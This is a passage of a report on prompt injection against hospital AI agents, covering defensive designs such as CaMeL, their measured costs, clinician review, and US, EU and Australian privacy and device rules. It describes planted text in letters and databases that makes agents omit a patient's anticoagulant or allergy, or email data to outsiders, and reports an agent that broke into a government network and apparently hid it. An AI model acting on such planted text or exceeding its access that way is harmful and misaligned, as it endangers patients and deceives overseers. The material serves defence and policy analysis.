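The comparison overstates the benefit of the redesign, because the original had basic web-security faults that a competent developer would fix anyway. Kearns also tested all the changes together. The screening program accounts for at most 6 of the 43 attacks that worked before the redesign and failed after it, and the tool lists for another 6. It is unclear what stopped the other 31. He ran each attack once per model and design, scored the results himself, sorted them by goal only afterwards, and did not try attacks written to get past the finished defences.

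Kearns proposes that the application copy Covid-Net's result into the report after the model has finished writing, then compare the model's summary with that result. He hasn't tested this, but it is a sensible way to protect any value that comes from a trusted program. A hospital could do the same with its medication list, placing it unedited beside the summary. As long as the hospital had recorded apixaban, the surgeon would see it there, even if the letter made the model omit it from the summary.

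### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Kearns' document agent still read untrusted text and decided what to write. A stricter approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. None of the designs lets an agent do arbitrary tasks.

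| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from preset actions and never receives their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change what a call contains, such as the body of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
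| Dual model | A planner has the tools, and a second model without tools reads the outside text | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes the whole task as a program before it runs | Falsify the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence any summary of the message that remains |

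CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model and code designs. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the parts. Suppose the surgeon asks for a summary of what matters for the knee operation and wants it sent to the anaesthetist:

1. The planner receives only her request. It writes a short program that fetches the chart, has it summarised, and sends the summary to the anaesthetist.
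2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the chart.
3. A second model, which has no tools, receives the chart, including the letter, and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter stores the summary with a label that determines how the program may use it. The planner never reads it.
5. Before anything leaves, a policy examines the recipient, the contents and the labels, and allows or denies the message.

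The letter's hidden passage reaches only the second model, which can't prescribe naproxen, open the neighbour's chart or choose a recipient. But that model writes the summary, so the passage can still cause it to leave out apixaban. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an injection as successful if the agent makes a call that isn't in the plan, or if the injection corrupts a value that the plan uses. CaMeL is built to prevent extra calls, but the incomplete summary is a corrupted value, and the program still sends it because sending the summary is part of the plan.

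### Security and lost usefulness

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in October on systems where one agent delegates to others. The tasks involved email, banking, travel and similar work. Across five models, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

Two older models account for nearly all of that improvement. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, it was already 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5, so the benchmark can show little benefit for newer models. The researchers warn that adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model therefore depends more on its design than on these measurements.

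On a separate set of 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Neither set of tasks was medical.

The few attacks that still worked exploited the way agents pass text to one another. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent collected information about job applicants from a database agent and included a summary of it in a request to a messaging agent. The database contained a planted instruction, which became part of that request. The messaging agent treated the request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address, even though all three agents were using CaMeL.

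Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending data through a separate channel from instructions. No attack succeeded after this change, but the average share of professional tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points. A hospital that uses one agent to read charts and another to send messages would need the same separation, because instructions in a letter could otherwise reach the second agent through the first agent's summary.

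### The trouble with open-ended chart review

Most tasks lost under CaMeL failed because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. This is a serious drawback for chart review, where one finding often determines what to look for next. In one *PhysicianBench* task, a woman with adrenal insufficiency reported fatigue and unstable blood pressure. The agent began with broad searches, then looked up blood tests such as cortisol and sodium, and later searched for related diagnoses that might be the cause. A planner with no access to her chart could have guessed some of those steps, but it could not have reacted to the results.

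The program could avoid this by fetching the whole chart. With a single-patient token, that wouldn't endanger other patients' privacy. But the second model would then receive every planted sentence in the chart, and the original plan would still have to include any order that depended on a surprising result. The planner could write branches, such as drafting an order for a repeat test if potassium is high. A false potassium value could then determine which branch runs, although it couldn't add a new one.

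Fixed plans can also go wrong without an attacker. Peters-Gill's team found cases in which an agent couldn't get data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The program then continued normally. In a hospital, this kind of error could lead to a dose based on last year's kidney test result.

Narrower jobs suit these designs better. To compile a medication list, a separate model could read each document and return only drug names from an approved list, and a program could then combine the answers. The hidden passage could make the model reading the letter omit apixaban, but the program would still add the drug from the hospital's own orders. If only the letter mentioned apixaban, the combined list would lack it. The program also couldn't connect a dizzy spell in a nurse's note with a dose change in a letter, which is the kind of judgement that makes chart review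 useful.

Patient intake is another good place to restrict input. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that when a chatbot stands between a patient and a doctor, the patient's description should be turned into a form with no free text. Such a form would have blocked the fake opioid guideline in Mindgard's test of Doctronic, because it would have no field for dosing rules. The patient could still report a false symptom, and some true details wouldn't fit the form.

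### What a clinician's approval adds

Draft-only designs rely on a clinician to catch what the other limits miss, and how well this works depends partly on what the clinician sees. Suppose the surgeon in the example receives the naproxen draft with the agent's summary. Naproxen is a common painkiller for a bad knee, and the summary doesn't mention apixaban, so the draft and summary appear consistent. Because the letter influenced both, comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem. The approval screen should take the patient's medicines and allergies directly from the record and show which document prompted the order.

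The screen could also show each change separately. Clinicians who reviewed draft tasks for *PhysicianBench* saw every proposed revision as a before-and-after comparison, with the comment that prompted it, and accepted or rejected each one. This format would make an unexpected new drug easy to spot. It is less helpful with a summary, which has no earlier version for comparison. Some planted text is also invisible on screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention a trick that hides instructions in characters an untrained reader doesn't see.

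Time is a bigger obstacle. The *PhysicianBench* reviewers took about 20 minutes per session, using a checklist and the patient's full record, and tasks needed at least two rounds on average. They checked a whole case and its grading rules, which is more work than checking one order, but a doctor who spent 20 minutes on each of 30 drafts a day would need ten hours. Requiring approval for every small step would take even longer, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. A hospital should therefore require approval only for actions that matter, such as orders, changes to the record and messages to patients.

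Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's suggestions and check them less carefully. It could become a bigger problem as the software improves, because a doctor who has approved hundreds of good drafts has less reason to expect a bad one, and an attack can succeed if the doctor approves just one bad draft.

A hospital most needs to know what share of wrong drafts its own clinicians catch during a normal working day, with the chart available and other patients waiting. The measurements from Hauke's and Doctronic's physicians don't answer this. Hauke's physicians missed nearly all the omitted diagnoses, but they didn't have the original letters to check against. The agreement rate from Doctronic's reviewers doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

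It could measure this by adding known errors to drafts in a realistic exercise with invented patients. Suppose an attack produces a wrong draft 25% of the time, as in Kearns' chart fields, and clinicians catch 80% of those drafts. The attack would then succeed 5% of the time, or 17.5% if clinicians catch only 30%. The exercise should include omissions as well as wrong doses, since they are probably harder to notice.

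### Agents that nobody approved

These limits apply only to agents the hospital knows about. Bettelheim reported in October 2026 that 72% of health-care leaders in the survey for Imprivata, which sells software for managing agents' access, said AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal IT approval. Gliadkovskaya (2026), in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*, specifies that this happened "at least sometimes". Only 17% of the executives surveyed thought their existing identity and access management was good enough for agents.

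Similarly, 70% of the 151 health-care leaders in another survey had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge (Pogorelec, 2026, *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*).

On 23 September 2024, the transcription tool Otter.ai recorded an online meeting of Ontario hospital physicians about liver patients, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025). The tool belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in 2023. According to Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, the physician had used his personal email address for hospital business, so he stayed on the invitation list after the hospital closed his work account. He had given Otter.ai access to his calendar, and it joined the meeting without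 him. It then emailed a summary and a link to the full transcript to all 65 people on the list. The discussion covered seven patients, and some of the recipients no longer worked at the hospital.

Nobody had attacked the tool or planted an instruction. A single-patient token would not have helped, because the tool got its information by listening to doctors and never connected to the record system. Either an up-to-date invitation list or a host who checked the names of everyone in the meeting would have prevented the breach.

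An agent can also come from outside the health system. Bettelheim cites a Cloud Security Alliance report that an OpenAI agent researching Australian health spending broke into non-public parts of a government network in the summer of 2026. The network held information on the country's universal health programme, and the agent appeared to try to hide what it had done. Limits on a hospital's own agents don't stop outside agents, so the record server still needs ordinary protection against hackers.

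An unapproved agent that uses a clinician's own login may be the hardest to control, because it could read everything the clinician can open and the log would show the clinician's name. According to Imprivata (2026), the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry body, recommends treating agents as a new category of insider, with managed credentials, limited access to records and monitoring for unusual behaviour. The monitoring should cover staff accounts too, since a doctor's account that opens 200 charts in ten minutes is probably not being used by the doctor.

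## What health-privacy and medical-device rules require

US law requires hospitals to limit and record access to patients' charts, but regulators wrote most of the rules long before hospitals used language models. Two hypothetical cases show how the rules apply. In the first, an instruction planted in a referral letter makes a hospital's assistant email a patient's whole chart to a stranger. In the second, a planted instruction makes the assistant omit a penicillin allergy from a summary. No data leaves the hospital, but a surgeon relies on the summary and orders penicillin.

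### A chart sent to a stranger

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, HIPAA applies to health plans, most health-care providers, and clearinghouses, which process billing data. It also applies to their business associates, the companies that handle protected health information (PHI) for them. HIPAA's Privacy Rule limits how all these organisations may use and disclose PHI, and its Security Rule requires safeguards for electronic PHI.

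The Privacy Rule's minimum-necessary standard requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what a task requires. Disclosures to another provider for treatment are exempt, so the hospital may send a complete chart to a specialist. Emailing PHI to a stranger with no permitted purpose would be unlawful however little the email contained. The standard matters more when the hospital decides which records the assistant can open. For instance, an assistant that books appointments does not need psychiatric notes.

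The Security Rule, found in the eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, requires a hospital to conduct an "accurate and thorough" analysis of risks to PHI and protect against threats it can reasonably anticipate. After EchoLeak and the doctor GPT, a hospital would struggle to argue that nobody could have anticipated prompt injection. The hospital must also re-evaluate its security when its operations change, which surely includes connecting an assistant to patient records.

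Hospitals must allow access to electronic health information only to people "or software programs" that have been granted it, according to the eCFR's *Technical safeguards*. An AI agent is a software program, so the hospital has to decide what the agent may open as well as what its users may open. The single-patient token would be one way to limit the agent's access, but the rule doesn't prescribe a method.

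The hospital must also record and examine activity in systems that contain PHI. The rule doesn't specify whether the log must include the text an AI system read, though the hospital would need that text to trace the email to the letter.

Some of the HIPAA Security Rule's detailed measures are "required", such as risk analysis, and others are "addressable", such as procedures for granting access to a particular program. A hospital can skip an addressable measure only if it documents why the measure would be unreasonable, and it must then use an equivalent if a reasonable one exists.

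If an outside company runs the assistant, the hospital needs a contract in which the company agrees to follow the Security Rule and report security incidents. If that company sends PHI to a model developer, it needs a similar contract with the developer. Failed attacks also count as incidents, so the company may have to report a planted instruction that the model did not follow. Such reports would be useful because the same instruction might fool another hospital's model.

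### Whether the hospital has to notify anyone

The eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* defines a breach as an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit and that compromises the PHI. HIPAA presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless the hospital uses at least four factors to show a low probability that the PHI was compromised. The table applies these factors to the emailed chart and to a variant of the EHRAgent patient swap, in which patient A asks a portal for his prescriptions and gets patient B's.

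| Factor | Chart emailed to a stranger | B's prescriptions shown to A |
|---|---|---|
| What the data contained and how identifiable it was | Name and full history | Drug names, perhaps without B's name |
| Who received it | An unknown attacker | Another patient |
| Whether anyone acquired or viewed it | The attacker's server accepted the email | A read the list |
| How far the hospital reduced the risk | It can't recover the email | It can ask A to delete the list |

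The first case is clearly a breach. The hospital could contest the second if nothing on the screen pointed to B, but it would have the burden of proof, which is another reason to keep a good log.

If a doctor had received B's prescriptions instead, the hospital might not have to notify B. HIPAA excludes unintentional access by staff who act in good faith and within their authority, as long as it leads to no further improper use or disclosure. The exclusion could stop applying if the doctor copied B's HIV medicines into A's chart and A later read them.

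The hospital must notify the patient of a breach without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it. The 60 days start when a staff member other than the culprit knows about the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence. EchoLeak showed the user almost nothing, so the discovery date for a similar leak could depend on when someone should have noticed it in the log.

A breach that affects 500 or more people also requires prompt notice to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Smaller breaches require a report to HHS after the end of the year. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of a state, major media in that state must also be notified.

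### The Johns Hopkins Bayview notice

Staff can expose patient data through an AI tool without prompt injection. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins Bayview notified 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded patient data to an AI tool the hospital had not approved. The hospital investigated and offered credit monitoring (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*).

A hospital that sends protected health information to an outside AI company for the hospital's own work needs a business associate contract with that company. Staff who choose a tool themselves will rarely have arranged such a contract, so uploading that information can be an impermissible disclosure even if the company never looks at it. Blocking unapproved sites and giving staff an approved tool for the same job would make such uploads less likely.

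### The omitted allergy

In the second event, the hospital's chart still lists the allergy correctly. The Security Rule defines integrity as the property that data "have not been altered or destroyed in an unauthorized manner". If the planted instruction had made an agent delete the allergy from the chart, the attack would plainly have violated integrity, but it is less clear that leaving the allergy out of a new summary alters any data.

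The stronger argument is that the summary is also PHI, which the hospital created and has to protect, and that an outsider changed what it would have contained. A hospital could argue that the source data is intact, but even on that narrower reading, the attack probably counts as a security incident, because the term includes interference with a system's operations. The hospital would then have to respond, limit the harm as far as practicable, and document what happened. Checking other summaries that drew on the same letter would be a sensible part of that response.

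The rule's technical measure for integrity wouldn't catch the attack. It calls for electronic mechanisms to confirm that nobody has improperly altered PHI. One example is a checksum, a number calculated from a file's contents and used to detect changes to them. The chart would pass this check because it hasn't changed, and so would the letter, which is exactly as the sender wrote it.

Breach notification probably doesn't apply either. Nobody outside the hospital acquired or received the patient's data, and the surgeon was allowed to use it for treatment. The best argument to the contrary comes from HHS's 2016 ransomware guidance, which suggests considering whether there is a high risk to the data's integrity, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Issues New Guidance on Ransomware* (2016). But that factor is for assessing an impermissible acquisition, access, use or disclosure that has already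 happened. In HHS's view, ransomware meets that condition because the attackers take control of the data, whereas someone who plants a sentence in a letter gains no control over the chart.

HIPAA would entitle the patient whose chart went to a stranger to a notice within 60 days, but it may not entitle the patient who receives penicillin, or his family, to one, even if he dies. Malpractice law or the hospital's policy on medical errors might still lead the hospital to tell them, but neither would necessarily lead it to alert other hospitals that received a letter with the same hidden text.

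### Records that a patient gives to a chatbot

HIPAA generally stops protecting a record once a patient gives it to a consumer app, because the app's developer is working for the patient, not the hospital. A company that a hospital hires to summarise charts is a business associate covered by HIPAA, but if a patient uploads the same chart to that company's consumer chatbot, HIPAA usually doesn't cover that copy. The same is true of ChatGPT Health, which is a consumer service. HIPAA does cover a chatbot that the hospital itself offers in its patient portal.

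More records are likely to move outside HIPAA soon. HHS's new Privacy Rule, which is separate from the unfinished Security Rule revision, takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to the GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Hospitals will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a patient's request for records, with one possible extension, and transfers to personal health apps will be free, according to Pennic's *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). Hospitals must comply by mid-July. The rule defines these apps as ones that neither HIPAA-covered organisations nor their business associates manage. Easier access helps patients, but it also gives attackers more charts to target where HIPAA's safeguards don't apply.

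The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) partly fills the gap left by HIPAA by covering vendors of personal health records outside that law. After a breach, these vendors must notify affected individuals, the FTC and sometimes the media, according to Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps*. The amended rule's definition of health services includes websites and apps that help people track diseases, diagnoses or treatment.

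A chatbot that combines hospital records with data from a fitness app seems to fall under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule. A general chatbot is less clearly a personal health record just because one patient pasted in her blood results. Companies could also challenge the rule's reach in court. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Issues Final Rule to Expand the Health Breach Notification Rule* describes the dissent from the 2024 amendments as a roadmap for companies that want to contest enforcement.

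If the rule covers the chatbot, an attack that steals lab results should trigger a notice. An attack that only makes the chatbot omit an allergy probably would not, because this rule, too, concerns unauthorised acquisition of data. The FTC Act, which HHS's *Developer Portal* lists among the laws that may apply to health apps, is broader and prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, so the FTC could act against a company that falsely promised to protect health data. Some states have their own laws, such as Washington's My Health My Data Act.

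### The stalled revision of the Security Rule

In January 2025, HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*. The proposal would make nearly all addressable measures mandatory. It would also require an inventory of technology that handles PHI and, at least once a year, a penetration test (a simulated attack). Neither requirement is specific to language models, but the inventory could help a hospital find unapproved AI agents, and the annual test could include a harmless instruction planted in a letter.

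The revision had not taken effect by early December 2026. In July, HHS moved its target for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The law firm expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones.

The EHR Association, which represents makers of record systems, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposed rule requires passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming a source. The association wants HHS to cite an existing set of health-care security practices, but the programme behind them has published nothing new since 2024, so they would offer little guidance on today's AI agents.

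The current rule already requires hospitals to analyse the risk of prompt injection if they can reasonably anticipate it.

### When software counts as a medical device

Device law addresses whether a product is safe and works, so it could apply to the omitted allergy more directly than privacy law does. But it covers only some products. In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A tool sold to detect cancer in scans is a clear example.

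Congress exempted some software for clinicians in 2016. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about care.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, without relying mainly on the software.

A chart assistant could meet all four conditions, especially if it links each statement to its source. An omission is a problem for the last condition, because a surgeon can't review the basis for a fact the assistant leaves out. However, the exemption depends on the software's intended use, which one successful attack wouldn't normally change.

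AI scribes that only draft a record of the visit usually count as record-keeping software, which isn't regulated as a medical device. Chatbots for patients can't use the exemption for clinicians' software, but a company can try to stay outside the definition of a device by offering only general information. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can consider how the company markets the product as well as its disclaimer. Utah's pilot waived state rules, but that doesn't settle whether a product is a device under federal law.

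Since 2023, makers of new internet-capable devices that contain software have had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, including a process for outsiders to report them. They must also list the device's software components and show reasonable assurance that the device is secure. A similar reporting process would be valuable for chatbots, because Doctronic's support system twice closed Mindgard's ticket automatically.

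Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration makes a similar distinction for scribes. A scribe that only transcribes and summarises a consultation is not a medical device, but one that suggests a diagnosis or treatment the clinician didn't mention generally is. The regulator has been reviewing scribes on this basis. Heidi's written rule against diagnosis helped keep it outside device regulation, and Mindgard got past that rule in a test. A user's deliberate manipulation probably doesn't change a product's intended purpose, but the result suggests that a regulator should test what a scribe can do instead of relying on its maker's description.

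The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering a prompt injection that makes a summary omit an allergy. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. A summary is an output, so altering it counts even if the chart itself is unchanged. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

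Medical software is usually high-risk under the Act only if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment, so a simple scribe may not qualify. The article was originally due to apply to such devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028. On either date, the article did not yet bind their makers in December 2026.

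### Official guidance that names prompt injection

Neither HIPAA's Security Rule nor Article 15 of the AI Act mentions prompt injection by name. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists related threats, including data poisoning and model evasion (crafting inputs to cause errors).

General security guidance addresses prompt injection more explicitly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes direct and indirect prompt injection in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a post comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, which explains why developers should not expect a complete fix for prompt injection. Both documents are advisory.

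A hospital can still use its contracts to require suppliers to address prompt injection. It could require them to test their systems with text planted in letters and images, and to report any successful injection, including one that changes a summary without disclosing data. The reporting requirement would then cover the omitted allergy without any dispute over the legal meaning of "integrity".
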